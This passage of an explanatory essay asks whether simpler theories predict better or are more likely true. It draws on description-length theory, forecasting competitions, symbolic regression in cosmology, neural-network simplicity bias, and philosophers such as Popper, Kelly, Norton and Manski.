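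The averaged version also assumes that the world is as patternless as a sequence of coin tosses, which the success of physics gives us reason to doubt. The version without averaging is harder to avoid. It shows that a preference for simplicity cannot guarantee low error for every source. Sterkenburg accepts this and claims only that the preference is sensible relative to the classes a person has chosen based on what they already know.

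In *Simple models in complex worlds* (2022), Falco Bargagli Stoffi, Gustavo Cevolani and Giorgio Gnecco imagine a simple and a complex class of rules with no members in common, and suppose that the data come from a rule in one of them, plus noise. They then calculate an amount of data that would be enough for a learner to select a rule from the correct class. Penalising complexity lowers this amount if the true rule is in the simple class and raises it if the true rule is in the complex class. They conclude that the penalty "can both favor and hamper learning".

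Sterkenburg replies that an upper limit on the data required does not determine how fast either learner succeeds. The goals also differ, since Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues ask when a learner will identify the correct class, while Sterkenburg compares prediction errors. A penalty can delay the move to the correct complex class with little loss of accuracy if a simple rule predicts almost as well in the meantime. But the result does show that the ordering of the classes relies on an assumption about the world, and users must choose a good one themselves because the theorems do not supply it.

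### When every candidate is false

Most guarantees for Bayesian methods and MDL assume that one of the candidate theories is true or nearly true. Grünwald and John Langford proved in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (2007) that when this assumption fails, these methods can keep making too many errors, however much data they receive.

A version of their construction applies to the sea bass example. Suppose 60% of the pictures are easy, and every rule labels them correctly. The other 40% are hard. The best rule gets a quarter of these wrong, so its true error is 10%. There are also infinitely many bad rules. Each in effect tosses a fair coin for every hard picture, so its true error is 20%.

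A sample of 10,000 pictures contains about 4,000 hard ones. A given bad rule labels all of them correctly with probability 2^(−4000), but one of the first 2^4000 or so bad rules will typically do it by luck. Specifying that rule takes about 4,000 bits, and there are no errors to record. Specifying the best rule takes only a few bits, but recording which tenth of the pictures it gets wrong takes about 4,690. MDL therefore selects the lucky rule, which makes twice as many errors on new pictures. Both totals grow in proportion to the sample, so more data do not reverse the choice.

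The problem is the code for the errors, which assumes that every picture is equally likely to produce an error, although all the errors occur on hard pictures. Every candidate combines a rule with this false assumption.

A Bayesian who averages over all the rules does no better at labelling. The lucky rules give conflicting labels to each new hard picture, so the average gives close to even odds on it. The Bayesian therefore gets about half of the hard pictures wrong, and makes twice as many mistakes as the best rule. Measured in bits, however, the average predicts better than the best rule and so gives a shorter description of the data. It uses about 0.4 bits per picture, compared with 0.47 for the best rule, because it separates the easy pictures from the hard ones.

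The Occam bound handles this example correctly. The lucky rule has an observed error of zero and a margin of 0.37, which add up to 0.37. If the best rule takes ten bits to specify, its observed error of 0.10 and margin of 0.02 add up to 0.12, so a learner who minimises the bound would choose it. Both methods penalise long rules, but they weigh each extra bit of length differently against an error in the data, and choosing the shortest total description is not always the best way to make few mistakes.

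## Do shorter theories predict better in practice?

No theorem guarantees that the shorter of two theories will predict better, so researchers have also tested the preference for short theories on data. Forecasters have the longest record of such tests. They fit a method to the earlier part of a series, such as a shop's monthly sales, and score its predictions for later months left out of the fitting.

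### Simple and complex forecasts

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, reviewed 32 papers containing 97 comparisons between simple and complex methods. The simple method was more accurate, or about as accurate, in 81 of them. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average. Green and Armstrong repeatedly asked other researchers for evidence favouring complexity, but found no paper whose evidence supported it on balance. They admit that their average is crude, because the papers define simplicity differently.

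They call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, regardless of its length or number of variables. In one of their examples, nine established regression models of US presidential elections each use a few variables and estimate a separate weight for each one from past elections. The forecaster Andreas Graefe put all 27 variables from these models into a single index and weighted them equally. The index had an error 48% lower than the typical model's and 29% lower than the best model's. It has more variables than any of the nine models, but describing it requires no fitted weights. There have been fewer than 27 presidential elections since the Second World War, so results from that period could not determine 27 separate weights.

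In the M forecasting competitions, the advantage of simple methods shrank over time. In the first, which the forecaster Spyros Makridakis organised in 1982, the two simplest suitable methods had errors 34% smaller than the more complex ones. The difference was 27% in the second and barely 1% in the third. Green and Armstrong suggest that entrants had learned from earlier results and submitted fewer of the kinds of complex methods that had failed badly.

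The fourth competition used 100,000 series. According to INSEAD's *Decision makers should rely on hybrid forecasting models*, sophisticated methods now had a significant edge. Pure machine learning still did worse than standard statistical methods, and combinations of the two did best. In the fifth, which used sales data from Walmart, pure machine learning won for the first time, with errors up to about 20% lower than the benchmarks'. The winner averaged the forecasts of several models, each built from many decision trees. Yet only 7.5% of the teams beat a very simple benchmark. These results count against Green and Armstrong's view, but less than they seem to, because Green and Armstrong consider averaging a simple method.

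By 2026, forecasters could also use large neural networks trained on many different series. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) compares several of them with a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle. On one set of short-range tests, TimesFM 3.0's errors were 30% to 49% smaller than the naive forecast's in all eight categories of series. But the naive forecast is easy to beat, and some of the networks may have been trained on the test data. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) reports that of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 such networks, only about 6% had never appeared in any network's training data. It therefore generated new series for its own tests. Of the five networks it tried, only TimesFM-3 kept its error relative to the classical methods within bounds for every kind of series, and only for monthly forecasts up to two years ahead.

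The change since 1982 is roughly what we would expect from two-part descriptions. A complex method fitted to one short series shortens the total description only if it saves more bits on that series than its parameters take up. A network trained on thousands of series uses the same parameters for all of them, so it can make up for their length by shortening the description of each series slightly. The competitions don't prove this explanation, because computers, methods and the choice of series changed too.

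### Five million formulas for the expansion of the universe

Forecasting methods differ in many ways besides length. In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) measured length directly. In symbolic regression, a computer searches for a formula that fits some data, choosing both the formula's form and its numbers. Most programs search partly at random and may miss good formulas. Bartlett and colleagues instead generated every formula of up to ten symbols from a small set of operations, about 5.2 million formulas, then fitted them to data and ranked them by total description length.

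They applied the method to the rate H at which the universe expanded at different times in the past. Let x be the factor by which distances have grown since the light we now observe set out. A simple form of the Friedmann equation, which cosmologists derive from general relativity, is

H² = θ₀ + θ₁x³.

The first term represents dark energy, whose density is constant in the standard model. The second represents matter, which was x³ times as dense when distances were x times smaller.

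The score has separate charges for symbols, parameters and residuals. Writing x³ as x·x·x, the Friedmann equation has nine symbols of four kinds, which take two bits each, or 18 bits. A parameter costs more the more precisely the data determine it. Bartlett and colleagues used two sets of data, 32 estimates of H from the ages of old galaxies and 1,590 supernovae, whose brightness indicates their distance. Converted to bits and rounded, the scores were:

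| Data | Formula for H² | Symbols | Parameters | Residuals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | θ₀x² (1st) | 7.9 | 3.7 | 12.1 | 23.6 |
| Galaxies | Friedmann (39th) | 18.0 | 5.4 | 10.5 | 33.9 |
| Supernovae | θ₀x^x (1st) | 10.0 | 7.4 | 1,018.8 | 1,036.2 |
| Supernovae | Friedmann (37th) | 18.0 | 12.7 | 1,012.6 | 1,043.3 |

The Friedmann equation, which cosmologists accept, leaves smaller residuals than either winner, but the difference is too small to offset its extra symbols and second parameter. Under the prior built into this code, the winners are about 1,240 and 136 times as probable as the Friedmann equation.

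Few people would conclude that H² really equals θ₀x^x. Bartlett and colleagues explain why the formula does so well. If x = 1 + z, then for small z the two formulas are

θ₀x^x = θ₀(1 + z + z² + …)

Friedmann: H² = H₀²(1 + 3Ωz + 3Ωz² + …),

where H₀ is the present expansion rate and Ω is the share of matter in the universe's present energy. This share happens to be close to one third, so the two formulas nearly agree for the recent past, which supplies most of the data. They disagree enormously further back. When distances were a tenth of today's, the fitted Friedmann equation implies that the universe was expanding about 18 times as fast as now, and the shorter formula implies a factor of 100,000.

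Better data would change the ranking. Bartlett and colleagues simulated measurements of H in a universe that obeys the Friedmann equation, and applied the same method. With errors of 20%, about the present level, the true equation needed roughly a thousand measurements to come first. With errors of 10% it needed a few hundred, and with errors of 5% it needed ten. So when data are few or imprecise, the shortest description can belong to a false formula even if the true one is on the list.

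The ranking also leaves out what cosmologists knew before they looked at these data. The 18 bits for the symbols would be fair for someone who had never heard of general relativity. If the code already contained that theory, specifying the form of the equation would take a bit or two. The equation's totals would then be about 17 bits for the galaxies and 1,027 for the supernovae, lower than the winners' totals. This is a reasonable defence of the claim about truth, provided the confidence in general relativity comes from other observations. Someone who uses such a code cannot cite the low totals as independent support for the theory.

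### Borrowing from existing theory

Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, gives a more extreme example. Cosmologists think that the universe expanded extremely fast just after the Big Bang, driven by a field φ whose energy follows some unknown formula. Only three measured quantities constrain that formula. The shortest description came from

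exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))),

which fits well but is unlikely to follow from any sensible theory of particles. Desmond then replaced the charge per symbol with one that makes combinations of symbols cheaper if they are common in a catalogue of published theories. The winner became θ₀(θ₁ + (log φ)²) or θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ), depending on the operations allowed. Desmond considers these formulas more reasonable, but with three measurements the judgement comes mostly from the catalogue.

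Astronomers compare how strongly stars and gas in galaxies accelerate with how strongly the visible matter should make them accelerate. When Desmond and colleagues applied the exhaustive search to this relation, most of the best formulas levelled off to a constant at very low accelerations. The search gave the same result on mock data generated from a formula that doesn't level off. In that test, where the right answer was known, the shortest formulas described the range covered by the data well but went wrong outside it.

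The standard account can rank first when more of the theory is fixed in advance. Mouta, Sousa-Neto and Alcaniz (2026), in *Is Dark Energy Dynamical?*, kept the Friedmann equation and searched only for a formula for the density of dark energy over time. There are hints in recent surveys of galaxies and supernovae that this density changes. The search generated 361,432 candidates, and the standard constant density ranked first, about nine bits ahead of the runner-up. The third-ranked formula, an exponential, fitted better by about two bits but needed about ten more bits for its symbols.

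The data barely distinguish between the candidate formulas. Among the 150 best, the density of dark energy at an early time (redshift of about 2.33) ranges from 0.72 to 1.81 times its present value, yet the distances they predict for that time differ by less than 3%. Mouta and colleagues therefore describe a constant density as the most economical description among the formulas they searched, and do not rule out a changing one. They used only one collection of supernovae, and other collections have given stronger hints that the density changes.

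Such a search doesn't always favor the standard formula. Astronomers usually describe the density of dark matter around galaxies and clusters with the Navarro–Frenk–White (NFW) profile, which computer simulations suggested. *Constraining dark matter halo profiles with symbolic regression* (2025) analyses mock data for which the NFW profile gives the shortest description even when other formulas fit better. But Martín, Yasin and colleagues (2026) found several formulas that beat it on real measurements of how dark matter bends light, reported in *Symbolically regressing dark matter halo profiles using weak lensing*. The new formulas imply higher masses on average.

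### Tests on unseen data

These rankings identify the shortest description, but they do not measure how well it predicts. Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026) tested predictions in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, using seven known formulas. For each formula, they generated 100 readings with random errors and collected 100 wrong formulas that fitted those readings better than the true one did. They then ranked the candidates by several criteria and tested the top-ranked ones on 10,000 new readings without errors.

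Description length did best overall. Its top choices had the lowest or nearly the lowest error on new data for six of the seven formulas. For the seventh, it penalised complexity too heavily and did not choose formulas that captured the shape of the curve better. On average, it ranked the true formula about fifth, compared with sixth for the Bayesian information criterion, ninth for Akaike's criterion and 62nd for fit alone.

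However, the design favours a penalty on length. Soltani and colleagues created the incorrect formulas by replacing part of the true one with a random, often long, expression, and kept only those that overfitted. They report that an earlier study by Fitria Ramlan and co-authors, which used 20 real data sets, was inconclusive. Criteria weighted towards accuracy tended to overfit, those weighted towards simplicity tended to underfit, and none worked reliably across the data sets.

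Machine-learning researchers had argued over the same question in the 1990s, mostly about decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether a fish is longer than 40 centimetres, and gives each final group a label. In 1996 the computer scientist Geoffrey Webb took trees from a standard program, C4.5, and made them larger without changing how they labelled any of the training data. His procedure looked for regions that contained no training cases and relabelled some of them to match similar cases nearby. On average, across a variety of common test problems, the larger trees predicted new cases more accurately than the originals.

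This is a clear counterexample to the rule that, of two trees with the same fit, the one with fewer questions will predict better. It is less damaging to description length in general. Webb assumed that similar cases tend to have the same label, and a code that gave short descriptions to trees with this property could make some of the larger trees shorter to describe. But anyone who defends description length this way concedes that the better predictions came from the assumption about similarity, and that counting questions was a poor guide.

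Pedro Domingos used Webb's result in a 1999 critique of Ockham's razor in data mining. He accepted one version of the razor, which is to choose the simpler of two models that predict new data equally well, because simplicity is useful in itself. Another version is to choose the simpler of two models that fit the training data equally well, on the grounds that it will predict better, and he held that this is false as a general rule. He pointed to small, noise-free problems where researchers had listed every tree that fitted the data perfectly, and the smallest trees were often not the most accurate. Combining many trees also usually improves predictions, even though the result is more complicated than any single tree. Domingos attributed overfitting to the number of models a program tries rather than to their complexity, which agrees with Pearl's point about the Occam bound.

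According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), very sparse models perform about as well as complicated ones on most tables of data with noisy outcomes, because such data usually allow many models of nearly equal accuracy. This supports Domingos's first version of the rule. In these cases, a doctor who uses a short checklist loses little accuracy, but should not expect the checklist to predict better because it is short.

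### The case for complex models

In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues argue that complex models are sometimes essential to scientific progress. They distinguish two meanings of simplicity. A model can be simple because it has few components, such as causes or variables, or because it is constrained, meaning it could fit only a narrow range of possible data. A model can be simple in one sense but not the other. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, has many components but makes extremely precise predictions.

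Dubova and colleagues argue that a constraint improves predictions if it is roughly true of the subject and harms them if it is not. Most untested drugs may have no effect, so it is sensible to start by assuming that a new drug has none. Aspirin has many known effects, so a model that allows for several side effects may predict better than one that allows for none. They accept that complex models have shown little advantage in some fields, including predicting whether offenders will reoffend.

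The most surprising evidence from Dubova and colleagues concerns models with more parameters than data points. Suppose noisy readings come from a cubic curve. A straight line is too rigid to follow them, a cubic predicts well, and a polynomial of degree 20 swings wildly between the readings. But in an example they reproduce, a polynomial of degree 1,000 predicts about as well as the cubic. Errors on new data rise and then fall again as parameters are added, a pattern called double descent.

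It happens because a polynomial with that many coefficients can pass through all the readings in infinitely many ways, and the fitting procedure tends to produce some of them rather than others. If it produces small coefficients, for instance, the curve can stay smooth between the readings. Dubova and colleagues call such effects implicit regularization, since the procedure constrains the model without an explicit penalty for complexity. They add that it is still an open question how well these models predict in entirely new settings.

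Their other main cases come from scientific practice. The neural network AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences, which simpler theories had failed to do. Climate scientists combine dozens of models from different groups instead of picking the simplest or the best. The models make different assumptions about processes that nobody fully understands, so relying on one model would hide much of the uncertainty.

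Winsberg, in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, draws the stronger conclusion that there is no reason to insist that all of reality suits simple theories. Newton could derive the tides and the orbits of planets from four equations. Winsberg argues that AlphaFold is also a triumph of prediction but has no simple theory behind it, because proteins lack the separation of scales that allows short laws for planets. A protein's shape depends on individual atoms, hydrogen bonds and the surrounding liquid, which all matter at roughly the same scale.

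This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will find a one-line formula for protein shapes, but it doesn't show that AlphaFold fails to compress them. Suppose a network has 100 million parameters of 16 bits each, or 1.6 billion bits. If a typical protein has 300 amino acids, and each has two angles recorded at five bits apiece, the shape of one protein takes 3,000 bits. If the network predicted shapes to this precision, it would be longer than a list of 100,000 of them but nearly 200 times shorter than a list of 100 million. Newton's laws are far shorter than the network, but a long theory can still be a large compression if it covers enough cases. Winsberg's examples therefore count against expecting good theories to be short in absolute terms, and much less against preferring the shortest total description.

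### Parameters and bits

Defenders of description length respond to all the cases with many parameters by arguing that the number of parameters is a poor measure of length. A network with a million parameters may still encode a short rule.

The sender doesn't have to transmit the network's parameters. Suppose sender and receiver both have 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, but only the sender knows the correct labels. A plain list of the labels takes about 199,000 bits, and a list of a network's million parameters would take millions. Instead, both parties run the same training program from the same starting values. After each batch of labels, both retrain the network on all the labels sent so far, and its predicted probabilities determine the code for the next batch. This extends the method used for the biased coin, where a running estimate made it unnecessary to send the bias. If the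 labels take half a bit each on average, the message has 30,000 bits plus the length of the training program, however many parameters the network has.

The reply is correct, but with this code the message is short only if the network predicts each new batch well from the earlier ones. A short description of the labels and accurate prediction of them are therefore almost the same thing, so the success of large networks cannot serve as independent evidence that shorter theories predict better. To get such evidence, researchers have to measure the simplicity of what a network learns separately from its accuracy, and test what happens when the preference for simple rules changes.

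In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Nature Communications, 2025), Chris Mingard, Henry Rees, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Ard Louis studied rules that turn seven binary inputs into one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each rule can be written as a string of 128 binary digits, and there are 2^128 rules. They estimated the complexity of each string with a compression method. When they set a network's parameters at random, it produced simple rules far more often than complex ones, much as the natural processes Louis had studied with Dingle favour simple outputs.

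Mingard and co-authors then trained networks on some of the 128 cases and tested them on the rest. Ordinary networks predicted well when the true rule was simple. They then drew the starting parameters from a much wider range, which weakens the bias toward simple rules but leaves the number of parameters unchanged. These networks could still fit the training cases perfectly, but they made far more mistakes on the others. The parameter count therefore cannot explain the difference. Complex rules exponentially outnumber simple ones, so without a bias strong enough to offset this, training will usually produce one of the many complex rules that fit.

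This is some of the best evidence for the description-length reply, because the experimenters changed the preference for simplicity while holding network size fixed. But when the true rule was complex, the ordinary networks also predicted poorly, and their preference for simplicity helped them little or not at all. The strings are also short, and estimates of complexity from compression are least reliable for short strings.

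Other evidence suggests that a simple model may be easier to find by training a complex one first. Dubova and colleagues describe methods that train a complex model and then convert it into a simpler one of equal accuracy. Simple models trained directly on the same data tend to do worse. In one project, psychologists fitted a complex model to about 40 million moral decisions and used its successful predictions to improve simpler theories of moral judgement. Consistent with the reply, such results show that the complex model was larger than its predictions required, but they also show that choosing a simple model from the start would have led to worse predictions. A network's low error rate does not establish that it has found the law behind the data.

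## Is simplicity evidence that a theory is true?

A theory can predict well without being true. For about 1,400 years, astronomers forecast the positions of the planets with Ptolemy's system, in which the Sun and planets circle a motionless Earth. A true theory can also predict badly if there are too few data to determine all the numbers in it. The philosopher Kevin Kelly points out in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005) that this would remain a problem even if God told us the theory's true form. Akaike's criterion is a guide to prediction, so it does not show that the simpler theory is true. The difference between predicting well and being true matters to anyone who wants to change what happens, since a falling barometer predicts a storm but holding its needle still would not prevent one.

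### Short statements and few things

"Simple" can describe a theory or the world according to that theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry calls a theory elegant if its principles are few and concise, and parsimonious if it assumes few kinds of things. Description length mainly measures elegance. Saying that there are 10²⁴ identical molecules takes hardly more bits than saying that there is one.

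The things a theory assumes are also hard to count. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity*, blaming a damaged lawn on twelve rabbits assumes more animals than blaming it on one deer and three rabbits, but fewer kinds of animal. Norton asks whether a gas is simpler if it is one continuous fluid or a collection of molecules. The fluid is a single thing but can be divided into infinitely many parts, whereas the number of molecules is finite.

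Elliott Sober also distinguishes two kinds of razor in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2026). Suppose that A explains some event and that B is an extra claim the explanation does not need. A "razor of silence" leaves B out, while a "razor of denial" says that B is false. The first needs no special defence, because A alone can never be less probable than A and B together. The second is riskier. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier used it against phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released, and he was right. But carbon-12, carbon-13 and carbon-14 are chemically almost identical, so chemists could also explain carbon's reactions with only one kind of carbon atom, and anyone who had denied that there were others would have been wrong.

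### Simplicity as a basic principle

The philosopher Richard Swinburne defends the most direct link between simplicity and truth. *Is Simplicity Evidence of Truth?* (2007) quotes the thesis of his 1997 book that, among theories that have equal scope and that predict the data and fit with background knowledge equally well, the simplest is "most probably true". Scope must be equal because a theory can become more probable just by claiming less.

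Swinburne's main reason for treating simplicity as evidence of truth is that infinitely many theories fit any finite set of data but make different predictions about what nobody has observed yet. No one treats them all as equally likely. He thinks only simplicity lets us choose among them, and that we could not have learned to rely on it from experience, because we need it to learn anything from experience. So he calls it an "ultimate a priori epistemic principle", a basic rule of reasoning that we know without evidence.

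The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a defence of this kind can be hard to tell from no defence at all. Kelly compares the preference for simplicity to a broken thermometer that always shows the same reading. The reading carries no information about the temperature, and a rule that always favours the simple theory likewise gives the same answer whether the truth is simple or complex. Swinburne could fairly reply that the same complaint applies to every basic principle of reasoning, including the expectation that the future will resemble the past. But his argument shows only that people need some ranking of theories before they look at the data, and a different ranking would also meet that need.

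### A head start for simple laws

In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler equations a higher prior probability. Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas show why. In the second generation of hybrids, one form of each trait outnumbered the other by an average of 2.98 to 1 across seven traits. Mendel concluded that the true ratio was 3 to 1. If he had spread his prior evenly over all possible ratios, a ratio of exactly 3 would have had a probability of zero, which Bayes's rule can never raise. If he had given it one chance in a hundred, his roughly 20,000 plants and seeds would have raised that to about 55%. So anyone who thinks that evidence can support an exact law has to give some exact laws a prior probability above zero.

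Jeffreys later suggested a formula for the head start. Write the law as a differential equation, and let k be the sum of its order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients. The prior probability is then 2^(−k). For the position s of a body at time t, this gives

at rest: ds/dt = 0, k = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, probability 1/8

at steady speed: d²s/dt² = 0, k = 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, probability 1/16.

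The philosopher Karl Popper objected that giving the second equation a lower probability than the first contradicts the rules of probability. A body at rest satisfies both equations, because zero is a steady speed. The second equation therefore holds whenever the first does, so it cannot be less probable. Jeffreys's defenders can avoid the contradiction by applying the second probability only to speeds other than zero. This makes the preference for simple laws consistent, but does not show that it is correct.

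Some Bayesians try to derive the preference for simple theories from fairness. Kelly describes a simple theory that can be true in only one way and a complex theory that can be true in ten. If each theory gets a probability of one half, each version of the complex theory gets one twentieth. If the evidence then rules out everything except the simple theory and one version of the complex one, the simple theory is ten times as probable as its rival. But one could just as fairly give all eleven possibilities the same probability, which would leave the simple theory with no advantage. Kelly concludes that being fair at one level always means being biased at another. This seems right, and it applies to the Bayesian Occam factor too.

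### Reasons to test and reasons to believe

Popper, unlike Jeffreys, argued that simpler theories are less probable. If parabolas include straight lines as a special case, a curve is less likely to be a straight line than a parabola. He saw this as a merit, because a theory that rules out more is easier to refute. With exact measurements, three points can refute the claim that a curve is a straight line, but it takes at least four to refute the claim that it is a parabola, so a scientist who starts with the line will find out sooner if it is wrong.

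Norton accepts this as advice about how to search. In 1929, Edwin Hubble proposed that galaxies recede at speeds proportional to their distance. He could have fitted a tenth-degree polynomial to his data. A straight line was easier to work with, and new data would have exposed an error in it faster. Norton points out that this would be good advice even if simple laws were no more common than complex ones.

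But a theory that is easy to refute need not be simple. Newton's laws together with the claim that all swans are white rule out more than Newton's laws alone, without being simpler. *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency* (Fitzpatrick 2013) recounts a more serious problem raised by the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Engineers rely on tested theories to build bridges, and doctors rely on them to prescribe medicines. Popper's method identifies theories that have survived difficult tests, but he gives no reason to expect their future predictions to be right.

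Bas van Fraassen holds that accepting a scientific theory only requires believing that it is correct about everything observable. He regards simplicity as a practical virtue that makes a theory easier to use and teach, but not as a reason to believe what the theory says about things nobody can observe. This view fits the choice between standard quantum mechanics and Bohmian mechanics well, because a physicist can calculate with whichever is more convenient without believing that the convenience reveals anything about the particles. Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, credits van Fraassen with the charge that it is wishful thinking to infer that the truth is simple from the fact that we would benefit if it were.

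This raises a difficulty because "everything observable" includes the future. Past observations fit the grue hypothesis as well as the green one, yet van Fraassen wants to allow people to expect green emeralds. He can say that reason permits this expectation without requiring it, but then reason would seem to permit expecting blue emeralds too. *The Material Theory*, which summarises Norton's views, rejects the idea that simplicity is like a value scientists freely adopt, as someone might adopt vegetarianism. On Norton's view, we have to show that a criterion for choosing theories guides us to the truth.

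### Simplicity as shorthand for background facts

Sober thinks there is no general answer to whether simplicity is evidence of truth. It is evidence in some subjects, because of facts specific to each subject. Biologists, for example, often prefer the family tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. Birds all have wings, so biologists infer that their common ancestor had wings, not that wings evolved separately in each group.

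This inference depends on how rare the changes are, which is the only reason their number matters. Suppose two related species share a trait that had a one in a hundred chance of arising in their common ancestor and the same chance of arising separately in each species. A single origin is then about a hundred times as probable as two independent origins. If the chance is one in two, a single origin is only about twice as probable. Wings are like the first case, but the loss of eyes is much closer to the second, since many kinds of cave fish have lost their eyes independently.

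Norton extends this to all of science. He imagines walking along a beach and finding one line of bird tracks, with left and right prints alternating. We assume that one bird made them, not two one-legged birds hopping in step, and we might say that this is the simplest explanation. Further on, tracks cross the sand in every direction. We assume a flock made them, although one bird could have, and Newton's rule of assigning the same cause to the same effects seems to imply a single bird. In both cases we rely on what we know about birds. Norton holds that every successful appeal to simplicity is shorthand for such knowledge.

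His best scientific example is how nineteenth-century astronomers worked out the path of a new comet. They began with a parabola because they knew that the comets people see usually have very elongated orbits, which look almost exactly like parabolas near the Sun. If a parabola did not fit, they tried an ellipse, and then a hyperbola. This procedure looks like Ockham's razor, since a parabola has one adjustable number fewer than an ellipse, but a preference for fewer adjustable numbers would have led them to start with a circle, which has even fewer.

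The obvious worry is how people know the background facts. The belief that most birds have two legs also goes beyond the birds people have examined. If simplicity helped to support that belief, Norton has only moved the problem, and if further background facts supported it, the same question arises about them. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* notes that critics have mostly attacked Norton over this problem, which goes back to Hume. It also reports the philosopher Thomas Kelly's suggestion that the natural place to challenge Norton is where people seem to reason well without local background knowledge.

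*The Facts of the Matter* (2022) objects that the main disputes about inductive reasoning are about its proper aims and standards, not facts. Two statisticians who agree about everything in their data can still choose different curves, because one wants accurate predictions and the other wants to identify the true law. This is a good objection to the claim that facts settle everything, but it does not support the view that simplicity is a general sign of truth.

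### Counting changes of mind

Kevin Kelly looks for a general link between simplicity and truth that does not assume the truth is simple. In one example, a machine emits a finite number of particles at irregular intervals, but nobody knows how many there will be or when the last will come. The task is to predict the total. Anne always gives the number of particles seen so far. Ben usually does the same, but after the second particle he expects another and answers "three".

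| What happens | Anne's answer | Anne's changes of mind | Ben's answer | Ben's changes of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two particles have appeared | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A long time passes with no more | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A third particle appears | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A fourth particle appears | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Ben has to go back to "two" eventually, because otherwise he would be wrong forever if no more particles came. After that, a third particle can still appear. If there are n more particles in total, Anne changes her mind at most n times, but Ben may have to change his n + 1 times. An early third particle would prove him right and save him a change, but he can't ensure that one appears.

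Kelly proves a general version of this result for problems in which finitely many effects appear one at a time, each after an unpredictable delay. The effects could be terms in a law. If a quantity seems constant, better instruments may reveal a slight slope, and still better ones a slight curve, but no finite precision can rule out a curve too slight to detect. Kelly judges methods by how many false answers they give, how often they change their answer, and how late the changes come. He compares their worst cases separately for worlds with no further effects, with one, with two and so on. Among methods that are sure to reach the truth eventually, the best adopt only the simplest theory compatible with the effects seen so far, and keep it for as long as it remains the simplest. For any other method, there is a rival with a better worst case for every number of further effects.

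The theorem does not imply that Anne's current answer is true, or even probable. Kelly compares Anne's rule to the directions a local resident gives a lost driver. The resident can send every driver to the motorway entrance without knowing where any of them lives, and a driver who ignores the advice risks an extra U-turn.

The result depends on comparing worst cases, as Kelly acknowledges. Suppose the question is whether any particle will ever appear, and the probability is 60% that one appears within a year, 10% that the first appears later, and 30% that none ever appears. Anne starts with "no" and changes her mind once if a particle appears, so she makes 0.7 changes on average. Ben starts with "yes", gives up after a year, and returns to "yes" if a particle appears after that. He makes one change if none ever appears and two if the first is late, averaging 0.5. Anne would have the lower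 average however long Ben is prepared to wait only if the probability that no particle will ever appear were at least one half, which would assume in advance that the simple answer is probably true.

Critics also ask why changes of mind should matter to someone who cares only about truth. Kelly answers that scientists rightly dislike retracting published results, and that needless retractions lengthen the route to the truth. He agrees that changing one's mind is often a sign of progress, but only when the evidence makes the change unavoidable.

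Fitzpatrick accepts that this goal has something to do with truth. His main objection is that it gives no reason to trust the simplest theory now. A variant of aerodynamics could agree with every flight so far but predict that aircraft will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. Kelly's theorem gives engineers a reason to keep the ordinary theory as part of an efficient long-term strategy, but it gives passengers who board tomorrow no reason to expect that the wings will work. Kelly could reply that nobody can give them one, because nobody has solved the problem of induction. Fitzpatrick thinks this reply concedes too much, because an account of scientific method has to explain why relying on science is reasonable.

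The theorem also does not apply to theories that make the same predictions about everything, since no method is sure to find the true one. It also depends on assumptions about what can happen. In a version Fitzpatrick describes, someone who bets that emeralds are green changes hypotheses at most once, while someone who bets that they are grue may have to change twice. Translating the hypotheses into other words does not affect the count, but the count relies on the assumption that emeralds switch colour at most once. Kelly's argument is therefore a good defence of simplicity as a policy for revising theories, but it does not establish that simplicity is evidence of truth.

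### Keeping every hypothesis that survives

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), the economist Charles Manski questions whether scientists should choose a single theory. He says he knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He adds that, as far as he knows, philosophers of science have not asked whether choosing a hypothesis for its simplicity leads to good decisions. He proposes that scientists instead work out what follows from each hypothesis that the data and credible assumptions allow, and report the range of conclusions.

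For example, suppose 1,000 patients try a new treatment, but doctors know the outcomes for only 800, of whom 480 recovered. The simplest hypothesis is that the other 200 recovered at the same rate, 60%. But the overall rate could be anything from 48%, if none of the 200 recovered, to 68%, if all of them did. If the old treatment is known to cure 59%, the simplest hypothesis favours switching. A doctor who wants to minimise the largest possible loss would stay with the old treatment, because switching could lower the recovery rate by as much as 11 percentage points, while staying could miss an improvement of at most 9.

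This is a strong argument against using simplicity to hide uncertainty when a decision depends on it. But to replace the razor in general, Manski's approach needs a way to decide which hypotheses to keep. The data also allow the hypothesis that both treatments will stop working tomorrow. If Manski included it, the range would run from 0% to 68% and the trial would be almost useless. He excludes such hypotheses by requiring credible assumptions, but people who disagree about simplicity may also disagree about what is credible.

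### Copernicus and Ptolemy

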